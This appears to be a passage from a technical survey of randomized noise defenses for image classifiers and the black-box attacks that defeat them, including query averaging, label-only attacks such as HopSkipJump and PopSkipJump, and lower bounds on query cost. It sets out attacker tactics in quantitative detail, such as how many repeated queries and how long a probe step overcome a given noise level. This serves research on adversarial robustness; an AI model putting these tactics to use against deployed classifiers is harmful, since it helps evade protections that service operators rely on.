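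The perturbation limit also helps explain why Byun and colleagues reported much stronger protection. They ran six attacks on ResNet-50 with 250 ImageNet images and up to 20,000 queries. Noise with a spread of 0.01 lowered the average success rate from 87.9% to 10.0%, and a spread of 0.001 lowered it to 29.5%. Three of the attacks used only labels, but the three that used scores also did badly against the larger noise, succeeding on 10.0% to 16.4% of images.

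These attacks had to stay within an ℓ2 limit of 5.0. The ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 in most later tests allows changes with an ℓ2 length of up to 19.4 on an image of this size. Javeri and colleagues tested both kinds of limit on CIFAR-10 in October 2026, with the same input noise of 0.01. Square Attack succeeded on 24.9% of images under an ℓ2 limit of 1.0 and on 80.5% under the ℓ∞ limit. A tight limit forces the attacker to take small steps, which noise hides best.

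### Noise only on uncertain answers

Input noise affects every query, including those of honest users. In *Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Aithal and Li (2022) tried to confine noise to attackers. When the highest softmax score is below a threshold θ, the defender adds normal noise of spread σ to every class's score and clips the results to between 0 and 1. (Aithal and Li call these scores logits, but they are probabilities.) A good classifier is usually confident about ordinary images, whereas an attack has to lower the top score before the label can change. The defender can therefore add heavy noise to low-confidence outputs, which honest users seldom receive.

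With σ = 0.1 on each probability, the noise in the difference between two margins has a standard deviation of 0.2, while the probe in the running example would change the margin by only 0.006. With a step ten times larger, the signal would still be about a third of the noise. Aithal and Li varied the step sizes of three attacks and found that the attacks' success changed little.

The experiments focused on targeted attacks. On 100 ImageNet images, with θ = 0.3 and σ = 0.1, the success rates of four score-based attacks fell from 96.5–100% to 0–8%.

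The design can fail against untargeted attacks. If only two classes have significant probability, the higher one cannot fall much below 50%. In the running example, the attacker lowers the correct class from 88% to 50%, where the label changes. With a threshold of 0.3, the defense would never add noise, so the attacker would receive exact scores throughout the attack.

The measurements fit this explanation. On the MNIST digits, Square Attack succeeded on 92% of images with no defense, 89% with θ = 0.5 and 10% with θ = 0.7. On ImageNet, where an uncertain network can spread its confidence over many classes, the success rate was 38% with θ = 0.3 and 15% with θ = 0.6. SimBA, which changes the image along one preset pattern at a time, succeeded on 96% with θ = 0.3 and 0% with θ = 0.4. The defender can stop more attacks by raising the threshold, but more honest users will receive noisy answers.

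Aithal and Li also compared their defense with Random Noise Defense. They list a 51.9% success rate for Square Attack against Random Noise Defense, a figure they took from Qin and colleagues' experiments. They set the distortion limits for their own attacks separately, so the comparison is weak evidence that either defense is better.

### Noise inside the network

A network passes an image through a series of layers, and the numbers that come out of each layer are its features. Nguyen and colleagues add fresh normal noise to the features at one or more layers each time the network runs. The noise reaches the margin through the remaining layers, so its effect depends on how strongly the margin responds to those features. Under the straight-line approximation, the chance of a wrong decision is

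arctan(√2 (ν/μ) × ‖∇ₕf‖ / ‖∇ₓf‖) / π

where ‖∇ₕf‖ is the length of the margin's gradient with respect to the noisy features and ‖∇ₓf‖ is its length with respect to the image. Nguyen and colleagues' theorem states that the chance of a wrong decision rises with an equivalent expression, in which ν and μ stand for variances instead of spreads. With noise on the image itself, the two gradients are the same and the formula reduces to the earlier one.

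The defender can use the second ratio to choose which layer to add noise to. A layer is a good choice if the margins of correctly classified images respond strongly to noise there, but few of those images are close enough to a boundary to change label. The ratio can also change as the attack moves the image. Nguyen and colleagues simulated one attack step on VGG-19 and found that the ratio rose. This should make later steps harder to judge, although one simulated step is weak evidence about a whole attack.

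They also added a fixed amount of noise to one layer at a time. In a ViT, layers with larger gradients gave more protection against Square Attack, with accuracy ranging from 48.3% at the layer with the smallest gradient to 77.3% at the one with the largest. This pattern did not hold in VGG-19, where the layer with the second-largest gradient gave the least protection of the four they tested.

A fair comparison between input and feature noise has to hold the loss of ordinary accuracy constant. Nguyen and colleagues did this approximately, choosing noise levels that cost about two percentage points on CIFAR-10. With 10,000 queries, accuracy under Square Attack was as follows:

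| Network | Input noise | Feature noise |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 27.1% | 58.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 48.8% | 52.8% |
| ViT | 61.2% | 62.7% |
| DeiT (another transformer) | 67.6% | 67.9% |

Only VGG-19 gained much from feature noise. On ImageNet, feature noise again looked best on VGG-19, where accuracy under attack at the lighter setting was 21.6%, compared with 6.9% for input noise. It also reduced ordinary accuracy more, by about 1.6 points compared with 1.0. At the heavier setting, the losses in ordinary accuracy were closer, and so was accuracy under attack, at 22.2% for feature noise and 17.8% for input noise. Input noise sometimes did better against NES, for example on DeiT.

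### Input, logit and feature noise in 2026

In July 2026 Dashtbani and colleagues compared the three kinds of noise under the same conditions, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, up to 10,000 queries and no averaging. They chose the feature noise for each network themselves. They used logit noise to represent Boundary Defense, but Javeri and colleagues, who gave logit noise the same label, describe noise with a spread of 1.0 on the logits and mention no confidence threshold, so these results are better evidence about logit noise in general than about Aithal and Li's design. Bandit, the only attack in the table not yet described, estimates gradients and reuses information from earlier steps and neighboring pixels. The table shows attack success rates.

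| Network and noise | NES | Bandit | Square Attack | SignHunter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, none | 99.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| input, ν = 0.01 | 96.3% | 46.6% | 89.8% | 73.7% |
| input, ν = 0.02 | 88.4% | 54.9% | 79.0% | 60.3% |
| logits | 87.4% | 51.1% | 66.2% | 43.1% |
| features | 84.9% | 57.5% | 70.9% | 45.1% |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet, none | 99.3% | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |
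| input, ν = 0.01 | 97.0% | 53.2% | 85.9% | 64.5% |
| input, ν = 0.02 | 83.8% | 53.3% | 75.5% | 52.2% |
| logits | 78.4% | 82.3% | 87.8% | 76.5% |
| features | 79.6% | 67.5% | 77.5% | 58.0% |

NES and Square Attack still succeeded on most images under every kind of noise. Input noise of 0.01 weakened NES, the attack that the gradient theory describes most closely, the least, although NES needed about 2,090 queries on ImageNet instead of 1,410. Dashtbani and colleagues do not report the probe step for NES, so readers cannot calculate ν/μ for these results.

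Doubling the input noise weakened NES, Square Attack and SignHunter, as expected, but made Bandit more successful on CIFAR-10. Byun and colleagues had seen the same effect on ImageNet, where Bandit succeeded on 8.4% of images with a noise spread of 0.001 and 16.4% with 0.01. One possible reason is that an attack that stops at the first wrong label is more likely to get one by chance when there is more noise. Nguyen and colleagues guard against this by counting an attack as successful only if the average output is wrong.

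Logit noise defended better than input noise against Square Attack and SignHunter on ResNet-18, but worse on ImageNet. Javeri and colleagues found the same reversal with SignHunter. The difference was especially large on the ImageNet ViT, where Bandit succeeded on 76.5% of images with no defense, 69.2% with logit noise and 25.1% with input noise. Logit noise's weaker results on ImageNet would fit the earlier calculation if probes move the margin more on the ImageNet networks, since output noise does not grow with the slope. The two comparisons are not fully independent, because the teams share a member. Both teams were also promoting a defense other than the two compared here.

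It is unclear from the results whether feature noise is worth the effort. On ResNet-50, it protected against Square Attack nearly as well as the larger input noise and lowered ordinary accuracy much less. On VGG-16, a close relative of the network where Nguyen and colleagues saw their largest gain, the protection was again nearly equal, but feature noise lowered accuracy about six times as much as input noise did. The best layer and noise level evidently vary between networks, so the defender has to search for them.

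Extra queries on their own seem to help Square Attack very little. Against input noise of 0.01 on ResNet-50, Javeri and colleagues measured a success rate of 83.5% with 1,000 queries, and Dashtbani and colleagues measured 85.9% with 10,000. One would expect such a small difference if the search had stalled on a reading that noise made look better than it was. An attacker with 9,000 queries left has little reason to use them on new squares when the same queries could make each reading more accurate.

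## Repeating queries and averaging the answers

If a defender draws new noise for every query, the attacker can send the same image several times and average the answers. Researchers use this attack as the standard test of a randomized defense. They usually call it expectation over transformation (EOT), a name from work on a different problem.

### From printed objects to random networks

In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues set out to make adversarial examples that work in the physical world, where the angle, lighting and camera noise change between photographs. An image optimized for one view often fails in another, so at every step their method draws random transformations, such as rotations and changes of brightness, and follows the gradient of the average result. On 1,000 ImageNet images, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label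 under 96.4% of random transformations. They also printed a plastic turtle that the classifier labeled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs.

A classifier that randomizes its own input poses the same mathematical problem as a moving camera. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used this to break several published defenses. Their attack had full access to the network and relied on the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

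∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))]

where t is the defender's random transformation. One of the defenses randomly switched off parts of the network. Averaging ten gradients per step reduced its accuracy to 0% under an ℓ∞ limit of 0.031. Another resized and padded each image at random, and its designers had called an attack on the full range of random choices "computationally impossible". Their own strongest attack had left 32.8% accuracy. EOT left none, even though Athalye, Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

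They also argued that a defense gains no robustness by making an attack take ten seconds instead of one. That argument applies only partly to query-based attacks, because the attacker pays for each query and the provider can count them.

An attacker without gradients can average the scores instead. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) describes a software library for such experiments, including a component that averages a classifier's predictions as well as its gradients over random transformations. Repeating queries can also reveal that a defense is random. In *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018), a simulated attacker sent every exploratory probe several times and discarded those with inconsistent answers, which raised the effective attack rate by 16.7%.

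### How many repeats an attacker needs

If one reading has variance σ², the mean of M independent readings has variance σ²/M and standard deviation σ/√M. In the running example, a probe lowers the margin by 0.03, and with output noise of σ = 0.1, the difference between two readings has a standard deviation of 0.14. Reducing that to 0.03 takes (0.14/0.03)², or about 22 readings at each of the two points. The comparison in random search is then correct 84% of the time, up from 58% with single readings. Reaching 95% takes about 60 readings per point, and 99% takes about 120.

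Reducing the spread by another factor of ten, to 0.003, takes a hundred times as many repeats. Each point then needs about 2,200 queries, so comparing two points takes about 4,400.

When the defense adds noise to the image, averaging M = 2(ν/μ)² repeats reduces the noise to the size of the typical signal, where ν is the defense noise and μ is the probe step. This takes 2 repeats when the noise equals the step, but 800 when the noise is 20 times the step. Making the step ten times larger cuts the number of repeats needed by a factor of 100, without adding queries. An attacker should therefore enlarge the step first, and repeat queries only once the blur becomes a problem.

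### Cleaner steps or more steps

With a budget of 10,000 queries, an attacker can make 5,000 comparisons between two points by querying each point once, but only 227 by querying each point 22 times. Whether fewer, more accurate comparisons are better depends on the attack.

For an attack that estimates gradients, repeating the same probe is a poor use of queries. By the straight-line approximation, the squared error of one direction's estimate is proportional to 1 + 2(ν/μ)²/M. An attacker with N queries can afford N/(2M) directions, so the squared error of the averaged estimate is proportional to

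(M + 2(ν/μ)²) / N

This is smallest at M = 1. A query in a new direction has new noise, just as a repeat does, so averaging over directions already averages the noise. The new direction also provides information about the gradient that a repeat doesn't.

Random search keeps or rejects each change separately, so it gets no such averaging for free. Suppose every change moves the margin by 0.03, a share q of the changes move it down, and the attacker judges each one correctly with probability a. The attacker keeps a helpful change with probability a and a harmful one with probability 1 − a. The expected fall per change is then

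0.03 × [qa − (1 − q)(1 − a)] = 0.03 × (a + q − 1)

If half of the changes help, the attacker makes progress by judging more than 50% of them correctly. With single readings, an attacker who measures both points afresh each time would need about 1,600 queries to bring a margin of 2.0 to zero. With 22 repeats it would need about 8,600, so averaging wastes queries here too. If only a quarter of the changes help, the attacker has to judge more than 75% of them correctly, and single readings would drive the margin up. With the best choice, about 28 repeats per point, the attack would take about 31,000 queries, three times the usual budget.

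Averaging also helps Square Attack because single noisy readings soon push its stored record so low that a good step beats it only about 1% of the time. If each reading is the mean of 22 answers, the record after 100 readings is about 1.95 instead of 1.75, and a good step beats it about 14% of the time. With 100 answers per reading, that rises to about 69%.

### What theorem 2 says about averaging

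Qin and colleagues argued that averaging can do only limited damage to Random Noise Defense. Byun and colleagues had also designed an attack for use against their small input noise and concluded that the defense was difficult to evade. Qin and colleagues based their argument on a theorem about an attacker who repeats both queries M times for each direction u:

g = (1/M) Σⱼ [f(x + μu + νvⱼ₁) − f(x + νvⱼ₂)] u / μ

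With a constant step size η, their bound on the average squared gradient after Q steps has the form

A/(ηQ) + η [B(½ + 2ν²/(μ²M)) + Cν²/μ + D(1 + 1/M)ν⁴/(2μ²)]

The constants A, B, C and D depend on the number of pixel values, the perturbation limit and how steep and curved the margin is. As M grows, the term 2ν²/(μ²M) approaches zero, but the term with ν⁴/μ² remains. Qin and colleagues concluded from this that averaging has a limited effect, especially when ν is large compared with μ.

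The estimator itself has no such remainder. As M grows, the average of f(x + νv) approaches the smoothed loss, written f_ν(x), and the estimator becomes

g = [f_ν(x + μu) − f_ν(x)] u / μ

This is the exact finite difference of a fixed function, which is what an attacker would measure on an undefended model with margin f_ν. Smoothing cannot make a function steeper, so the difference in brackets is at most L₀μ‖u‖, where L₀ is the Lipschitz constant. The squared length of g is then at most L₀²‖u‖⁴, which averages about L₀²d² for d pixel values and does not depend on ν or μ. Using this bound in the usual convergence argument gives A/(ηQ) + ηB/2, which is Qin and colleagues' bound without the leftover terms.

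The ν⁴/μ² term therefore comes from the way the bound is derived, not from the attack itself. A term of exactly this size arises if one separately bounds how far curvature shifts the average margin at each of the two points, then adds the two bounds. The actual shifts are nearly equal and cancel when one average is subtracted from the other. Even if the term reflected a real error in the attack, the theorem would not establish a floor, because the term is multiplied by the step size η. An attacker can make the whole bound as small as desired by taking more, smaller steps.

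Averaging is limited because it takes many queries and reveals the smoothed loss instead of the original one. Qin and colleagues note that the two differ by at most νL₀√d. The smoothed loss is still close to the right target for attacking the defended service, since the service also adds noise to the finished adversarial image. A negative average does not guarantee a wrong label on every draw, so the attacker may have to push the margin somewhat further below zero. Strong enough noise could in principle remove adversarial examples from the smoothed loss altogether, but the noise in these defenses is far below the levels used in proofs of robustness.

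### Tests with ten repeats

Qin and colleagues tested averaging with ν = 0.02 and a fixed budget of 10,000 queries, including repeats. The table shows attack failure rates, so lower numbers are better for the attacker. ZO-signSGD is a close relative of NES, and ECO searches over combinations of pixel blocks. SimBA works under an ℓ2 limit, and the others work under the usual ℓ∞ limit.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, M = 1 | M = 5 | M = 10 | ImageNet, M = 1 | M = 5 | M = 10 |
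|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 30.1% | 16.2% | 12.1% | 35.3% | 20.0% | 17.1% |
| SignHunter | 36.7% | 22.4% | 19.1% | 53.2% | 45.6% | 43.1% |
| SimBA | 65.0% | 46.7% | 39.6% | 89.1% | 87.8% | 86.9% |
| Bandit | 69.6% | 58.2% | 54.3% | 60.4% | 52.3% | 49.0% |
| NES | 48.4% | 45.2% | 44.3% | 76.2% | 77.5% | 78.1% |
| ZO-signSGD | 49.3% | 44.8% | 42.1% | 82.5% | 84.2% | 86.1% |
| ECO | 72.0% | 76.1% | 79.3% | 66.6% | 67.8% | 69.2% |

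Repeating each query ten times raised Square Attack's success rate from 69.9% to 87.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 64.7% to 82.9% on ImageNet. NES improved little on CIFAR-10 and did slightly worse on ImageNet, which Qin and colleagues attribute to its taking fewer steps. Both results fit the arithmetic above. Bandit and ECO fit it less well, because Bandit improved despite estimating gradients and ECO did worse despite being a search method.

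Qin and colleagues also point out that the gains shrink as M grows, which they see as support for their theorem. But the gains would shrink even without a floor, because averaging M answers divides the spread by the square root of M. Five repeats remove 55% of the spread, and five more remove only another 13% of the original.

This was a weak test for NES and ZO-signSGD because the probe step was 0.001, a twentieth of the defense noise. Reducing the noise to the level of the signal would have taken 800 repeats. By the straight-line approximation, ten repeats raise the chance of getting the sign of one comparison right from 51.1% to only 53.5%, while a probe step of 0.01 with no repeats would have given 60.8%.

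The same two attacks did better when Qin and colleagues let the query budget grow with the number of repeats, M, to 10,000 × M. With ten repeats and up to 100,000 queries per image, NES failed on 34.2% of CIFAR-10 images and 69.1% of ImageNet images. The average number of queries per successful attack on CIFAR-10 rose from 1,448 to 5,763.

A defender can respond with more noise, and the number of repeats needed grows with the square of ν. Going from 0.02 to 0.05 multiplies it by about six. An ordinary network makes too many mistakes at that level, so Qin and colleagues first fine-tuned theirs on noisy images or used an adversarially trained one. They then gave each attack its best probe step and its best choice of 1, 5 or 10 repeats. Square Attack's failure rates were as follows:

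| Defense | WideResNet on CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| noise of 0.02 | 11.6% | 10.1% |
| noise of 0.05 after fine-tuning | 37.8% | 14.6% |
| adversarial training alone | 49.9% | 15.9% |
| adversarial training and noise of 0.05 | 73.0% | 38.6% |

Noise of 0.02 on an ordinary network stopped only about one attack in ten against a well-tuned attacker. It helped more when added to adversarial training, where noise of 0.05 raised the attack's failure rate by about 23 points on both datasets.

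### Tests with up to a hundred repeats

In July 2026, Dashtbani and colleagues raised the number of repeats to 100, using Square Attack on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Their own defense, random logit scaling, multiplies all of a query's logits by a single random factor, drawn from a range such as 0.5 to 10. The table shows attack success rates.

| Defense | M = 1 | M = 5 | M = 10 | M = 25 | M = 50 | M = 100 |
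|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| input noise, ν = 0.01 | 56.76% | 77.36% | 82.70% | 96.97% | 92.79% | 83.69% |
| input noise, ν = 0.02 | 57.01% | 67.19% | 74.17% | 94.94% | 91.38% | 84.92% |
| logit noise | 56.51% | 66.41% | 69.91% | 87.18% | 88.94% | 84.36% |
| feature noise | 58.90% | 66.81% | 71.59% | 84.89% | 86.57% | 83.85% |
| logit scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 40.48% | 50.50% | 55.48% | 62.45% | 72.20% | 74.07% |
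| logit scaling, 0.5 to 100 | 35.97% | 42.79% | 44.94% | 63.91% | 72.90% | 71.89% |
| logit scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 36.34% | 41.22% | 42.53% | 75.73% | 70.13% | 73.24% |

The left and right halves come from separate experiments with different limits. For up to ten repeats, Dashtbani and colleagues used 2,000 images and allowed 1,000 steps, so the query limit rose from 1,000 at M = 1 to 10,000 at M = 10. For M = 25, 50 and 100, they used 1,000 images. Their general limit of 10,000 queries would leave 400, 200 and 100 steps respectively, but an appendix mentions 500 steps for M = 100, which does not match that limit.

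The growing query budget exaggerates the benefit of the first ten repeats. When Dashtbani and colleagues gave Square Attack 10,000 queries without averaging, it succeeded on 89.8% of images against input noise of 0.01, compared with 82.7% for ten repeats and the same number of queries. The starting figure of 56.76% is also doubtful, because another experiment in the paper, apparently with the same attack and network, gives 76.1% for 1,000 queries without repeats.

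Averaging 25 repeats beat the unaveraged attack against all four kinds of noise. But the improvement from 10 repeats to 25 is suspiciously large in some rows. Against the widest logit scaling, the success rate rose from 42.5% to 75.7%, even though the spread of the averaged readings fell by only about 37% and the attack had fewer steps. Something besides the number of repeats, M, probably changed between the experiments.

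Beyond 25 repeats, attacks on input noise became less successful again. At M = 100, their success rates against all four noise defenses were between 83% and 85%, even though the rates had differed by up to 12 points at M = 25. A shortage of steps would explain this, with noise no longer the main obstacle. At 100 repeats, 10,000 queries gave the attack only 100 averaged answers, and Square Attack needed 115 queries on average against the same network with no defense.

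Logit scaling resisted averaging better, with attack success rates of 72% to 74% at M = 100. Its noise grows with the margin. For factors between 0.5 and 10, averaging the noise down to the size of the signal takes about 2,400 repeats per point when the margin is 2.0 and about 24 when it has fallen to 0.2, so the attack is hardest at the start. Dashtbani and colleagues claim that a wider range of factors makes the attacker use more repeats. For an attacker who works with logits, the increase is small, about 20% from the narrowest range to the widest, because the average factor grows almost as fast as the spread. The three ranges also gave nearly equal protection at 100 repeats.

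### Lower bounds that hold for any attacker

All of these experiments test particular attacks, and a cleverer one might need fewer queries. Optimization theorists have proved limits that apply to every possible method. Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, considered an algorithm that tries to minimize a function of n variables and receives each value with fresh noise of variance σ². For strongly convex functions, which are shaped like a bowl, they proved that no algorithm can guarantee an average error below

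c √(nσ²/T)

after a large number T of queries, where c is a constant. Ten times less error therefore costs a hundred times more queries, just as in the averaging arithmetic, and no clever design can avoid this on every function of the class. The algorithm they propose in the same paper relies on repetition too. It compares two points again and again until it can be confident which is lower.

Random noise slows the attacker more when the defender draws it anew for each query. *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (Duchi, Jordan and colleagues, 2013) compares new noise with shared noise for convex functions of d variables with limited slope. An algorithm that sees two function values under the same random draw can reach an error of ε after about d/ε² draws. With a new draw for every value, it needs at least on the order of d²/ε². A defender who kept the same noise for neighboring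 queries would lose most of this advantage, because the noise would largely cancel when the attacker subtracted one answer from the other.

These theorems describe the worst function in a class. Jamieson and colleagues point out that their bound extends to non-convex functions, but only because that larger class contains the hard convex ones. The margin of a trained network may not be one of those hard functions. An attacker also does not need to find the minimum and can stop as soon as the margin is below zero.

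The formulas settle little when applied to the running example. With σ = 0.1, 150,000 pixel values and 10,000 queries, the constants in Jamieson and colleagues' proof guarantee an error of at least about 0.0002, which is tiny compared with the margin of 2.0. Duchi and colleagues' bound is much stronger. For a perturbation limit of 0.05 and functions whose gradient is never longer than 3, it implies that no method can guarantee substantial progress on every such function with fewer than about 67,000 queries. Yet Square Attack got past logit noise on 87.8% of ImageNet images with at most 10,000 queries, so real classifiers must be much easier to attack than the worst case.

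High dimension alone can make the worst case hard, even without noise. *Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization* (2026) proves a lower bound near-quadratic in the dimension for deterministic algorithms that receive exact values. For 150,000 dimensions, the square is 22.5 billion, while Square Attack needs about 74 queries against an undefended ResNet-50. The theorems explain why averaging takes many queries, but defenders cannot use them to guarantee that attacking a particular network will take many queries.

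### Repeating a finished attack

Repeating queries can also help an attacker who doesn't average the answers. If a randomized classifier mislabels an adversarial image 30% of the time, an attacker who submits it ten times has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) reports that randomness can directly make a defense more vulnerable to such an attacker and is often unnecessary for robustness. The paper recommends avoiding randomness whenever possible.

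A defense can stop attackers from averaging out the distortion by making it a fixed function of the input. *ADS-C* (2026), which protects classifiers against copying, takes this approach so that repeating a query returns exactly the same scores and gives the attacker no new information. The drawback is that any input the distortion mislabels is mislabeled every time.

For a noise defense, the simplest version would seed the random draw with the image itself. That would prevent averaging over exact repeats but not over near-copies. Changing one pixel value by a single brightness step gives a new seed and typically moves the margin in the running example by about 0.00003, a thousandth of the signal, so the attacker could average over such copies almost as easily as before. To resist this, the distortion has to change smoothly from one image to the next, but then the attacker is querying a fixed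 function that has its own slopes.

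## Attacks that use only the predicted label

If a defender corrupts the scores, the attacker can ignore them and switch to a decision-based attack. Such an attack works at the model's decision boundary, where the margin is zero and a small probe can change the label.

HopSkipJump, from Chen and colleagues, works in the opposite direction from Square Attack, starting with a badly distorted image that the classifier already gets wrong and moving it toward the original while keeping it misclassified. More queries bring the image closer to the original, so researchers usually report the remaining distance after a given number of queries.

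### HopSkipJump step by step

1. The attacker blends the original image with random noise and raises the share of noise until the label changes.
2. On the straight line between this image and the original, the attacker queries the midpoint, keeps the half whose two ends have different labels, and repeats until the remaining stretch is tiny. The misclassified end of that stretch is the boundary point.
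3. From the boundary point, the attacker sends 100 short probes in random directions and uses their labels to estimate which way leads straight out of the correct region.
4. The attacker steps that way. In round t, the first step to try is the current distance from the original divided by √t. If the correct label comes back, the attacker halves the step and tries again.
5. The attacker returns to step 2 with the new image, and sends 100√t probes in round t.

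The estimate in step 3 is an average:

v = (1/B) Σ φ(x + δu_b) u_b

Here B is the number of probes, δ is their length, and each u_b is a random unit vector. The factor φ is +1 if the classifier misclassifies the probe and −1 otherwise. The formula therefore adds the directions of misclassified probes and subtracts the others, so their components along the boundary tend to cancel.

At a sharp, flat boundary, labels are nearly as useful as scores. For an image with 150,000 pixel values, 100 labels give a direction with a cosine similarity of about 0.02 to the true one. NES reaches the same similarity with 60 exact score comparisons.

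On ImageNet, each binary search in the ℓ2 version of the attack takes about 26 queries. Almost all of the attack's queries are probes, about 12,300 in the first 32 rounds.

Chen and colleagues proved that a version of the attack with exact gradients converges to a point where the line from the original input meets the decision boundary at a right angle. This may not be the nearest point on the boundary.

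### One false answer

Adding noise to each query makes labels near the boundary random, and a single wrong label can make binary search miss the boundary. For example, if the line from the misclassified image to the original is divided into eight equal segments, binary search needs three answers to find the segment that contains the boundary. If that is segment 3, the true label at the midpoint would make the search keep segments 1 to 4. If noise flips that label, the search keeps segments 5 to 8 instead. It never returns to the first four segments, so it ends in segment 5 even if the next two answers are true.

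If each label is wrong with probability 0.2, the answers in a search with three answers are all correct only 51% of the time. With 26 answers, they are all correct 0.3% of the time. Even if the probability of a wrong label is 0.05, all 26 are correct only 26% of the time.

The obvious fix for the attacker is to repeat every query and take a majority vote. In the example, an attacker who queries each of the three points 11 times, for 33 queries in total, finds the right segment 97% of the time. This wastes queries because a vote of six to five counts the same as eleven to none, and because the attacker uses as many queries on easy points as on doubtful ones.

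When Chen and colleagues attacked a defense that classifies random points around each image and takes a vote, the binary search became unstable, so they let it stop sooner, once the remaining interval was 1% of the line. With 2,000 queries, HopSkipJump then succeeded on 82% of MNIST digits under a loose ℓ∞ limit of 0.3. They concluded that this kind of randomness does not prevent the attack, but the vote removes much of the randomness before the attacker sees a label.

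### PopSkipJump's noisy binary search

Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, redesigned the attack for classifiers whose answers vary. They measure position x along the line from 0 at the misclassified image to 1 at the original, and assume that the probability of the correct label is

p(x) = ε + (1 − 2ε) σ(s(x − z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−4t))

The boundary is at z, where the classifier returns the correct label half the time. The steepness s is how abruptly the answers change there, and ε is the rate of wrong answers far from the boundary. With infinite s and zero ε, this is an ordinary classifier. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues plotted real probabilities along such lines and found roughly this shape for almost all the images they checked.

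The model fits input noise well. Near a flat boundary, the probability that noise pushes an image across falls smoothly with the image's distance from the boundary. The noise makes the change between labels more gradual without moving the boundary.

The search keeps a probability for every combination of z, s and ε on a grid, starting with all combinations equally likely. It queries the point whose answer should reveal the most about the three values, updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, and repeats.

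In the eight-segment example, an attacker who already knows that the boundary is sharp and that each label is wrong with probability 0.2 starts by giving each segment a 12.5% chance of containing the boundary. After each answer, the attacker multiplies the probability of each segment on the indicated side by 0.8 and of each other segment by 0.2, then rescales so that the total is 100%. The best next query is the one that splits the probability most evenly.

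| Query | Between segments | Answer puts the boundary | Probability of segment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 and 5 | right (false) | 5% |
| 2 | 5 and 6 | left | 9% |
| 3 | 4 and 5 | left | 17% |
| 4 | 3 and 4 | left | 27% |
| 5 | 2 and 3 | right | 46% |
| 6 | 3 and 4 | left | 60% |
| 7 | 2 and 3 | right | 77% |
| 8 | 3 and 4 | left | 86% |
| 9 | 2 and 3 | right | 93% |
| 10 | 3 and 4 | left | 96% |

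The third query goes back to the midpoint, which ordinary binary search never does, and its true answer cancels the false one. This run was slightly lucky, since on average two answers in ten are false. The attacker needs about eight more true answers than false ones, so a typical search would take about 13 queries, compared with 33 for majority voting.

### How many probes to send

False labels also weaken the direction estimate. PopSkipJump sets a target C for the cosine similarity, equal to what HopSkipJump would reach in the same round without noise, and sends

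n ≈ C²(d − 1) / (α²(1 − C²))

probes, where d is the number of pixel values. The quantity α measures how much one label reveals about the direction. It is about 0.80 when the boundary is sharp and the attacker stands exactly on it, and false answers multiply it by 1 − 2ε. At ε = 0.2, the attacker needs 1/0.36 times as many probes, or 278 instead of 100. Repeating each probe three times and taking a vote would need about 480 queries for the same accuracy.

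The same formula determines when the binary search ends. A badly placed starting point makes each probe less informative, so a better search reduces the number of probes needed later. PopSkipJump recalculates n every ten queries and stops searching once the last ten have changed n by ten or less.

The length of the probes matters most against input noise. If a probe changes each pixel value by about μ and the defense noise has a spread of ν, then under the straight-line approximation the noise multiplies the required number of probes by 1 + (ν/μ)². The factor for score comparisons was 1 + 2(ν/μ)² because each comparison uses two noisy readings.

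HopSkipJump's probes are extremely short. For an MNIST digit at an ℓ2 distance of 1 from the original, a probe changes a typical pixel value by about 0.00005, so with noise of 0.01 the attack would need about 48,000 times as many probes. PopSkipJump makes its probes about 220 times longer, which reduces that factor to 2. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the longer probes did not harm the attack on noise-free networks. But the probes shrink as the attack approaches the original, so noise hinders the attacker more in later rounds.

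The exact formula for n may matter less than it seems. In an appendix experiment, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues gave HopSkipJump up to five times as many probes per round on a noise-free network, and the attack made about the same progress per query.

### Tests on randomized classifiers

The simplest test replaced a fixed share of an MNIST network's predicted labels with other labels chosen at random. The table gives the median distance reached, on the paper's own scale, with the median number of queries in parentheses. Boundary Attack is an older method that takes random steps near the decision boundary and keeps those that leave the input misclassified.

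| Labels replaced | PopSkipJump | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, three repeats | Boundary Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 (14,270) | 0.61 (12,844) | 0.59 (38,532) | 0.46 (27,560) |
| 5% | 0.63 (17,856) | 2.16 (13,333) | 0.75 (42,009) | 15.58 (27,561) |
| 10% | 0.65 (17,931) | 3.67 (13,108) | 1.32 (40,813) | 15.84 (27,551) |

The noise barely affected PopSkipJump, which used about a quarter more queries. But the noise was milder than it sounds, because a replaced label becomes one of the nine other digits, so on the misclassified side only one replacement in nine restores the correct label.

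Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested four other kinds of randomness on MNIST and CIFAR-10:

- drawing the label at random according to the softmax probabilities, with a temperature that sets how random the draw is
- dropout, which switches off random parts of the network
- normal noise on the input, as in Random Noise Defense
- random cropping and resizing of the image

The last three come from published defenses. After 32 rounds, PopSkipJump's median distance was nearly the same for every kind and strength of noise, and close to what HopSkipJump achieved on the same network without noise. HopSkipJump failed even with little noise. When labels were drawn at random, majority voting could make it work, but only with several orders of magnitude more queries than PopSkipJump. Much of that gap came from HopSkipJump's short probes.

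Simon-Gabriel and colleagues concluded that the defenses offer "almost no extra robustness" to decision-based attacks. That is true per round, but an attacker pays per query, and at high noise levels PopSkipJump could need a million queries for one image. Those queries would cost $2,400 at the 2018 price and take more than nine hours at 1,800 requests a minute. The researchers acknowledge that whether such attacks are feasible depends heavily on the noise level.

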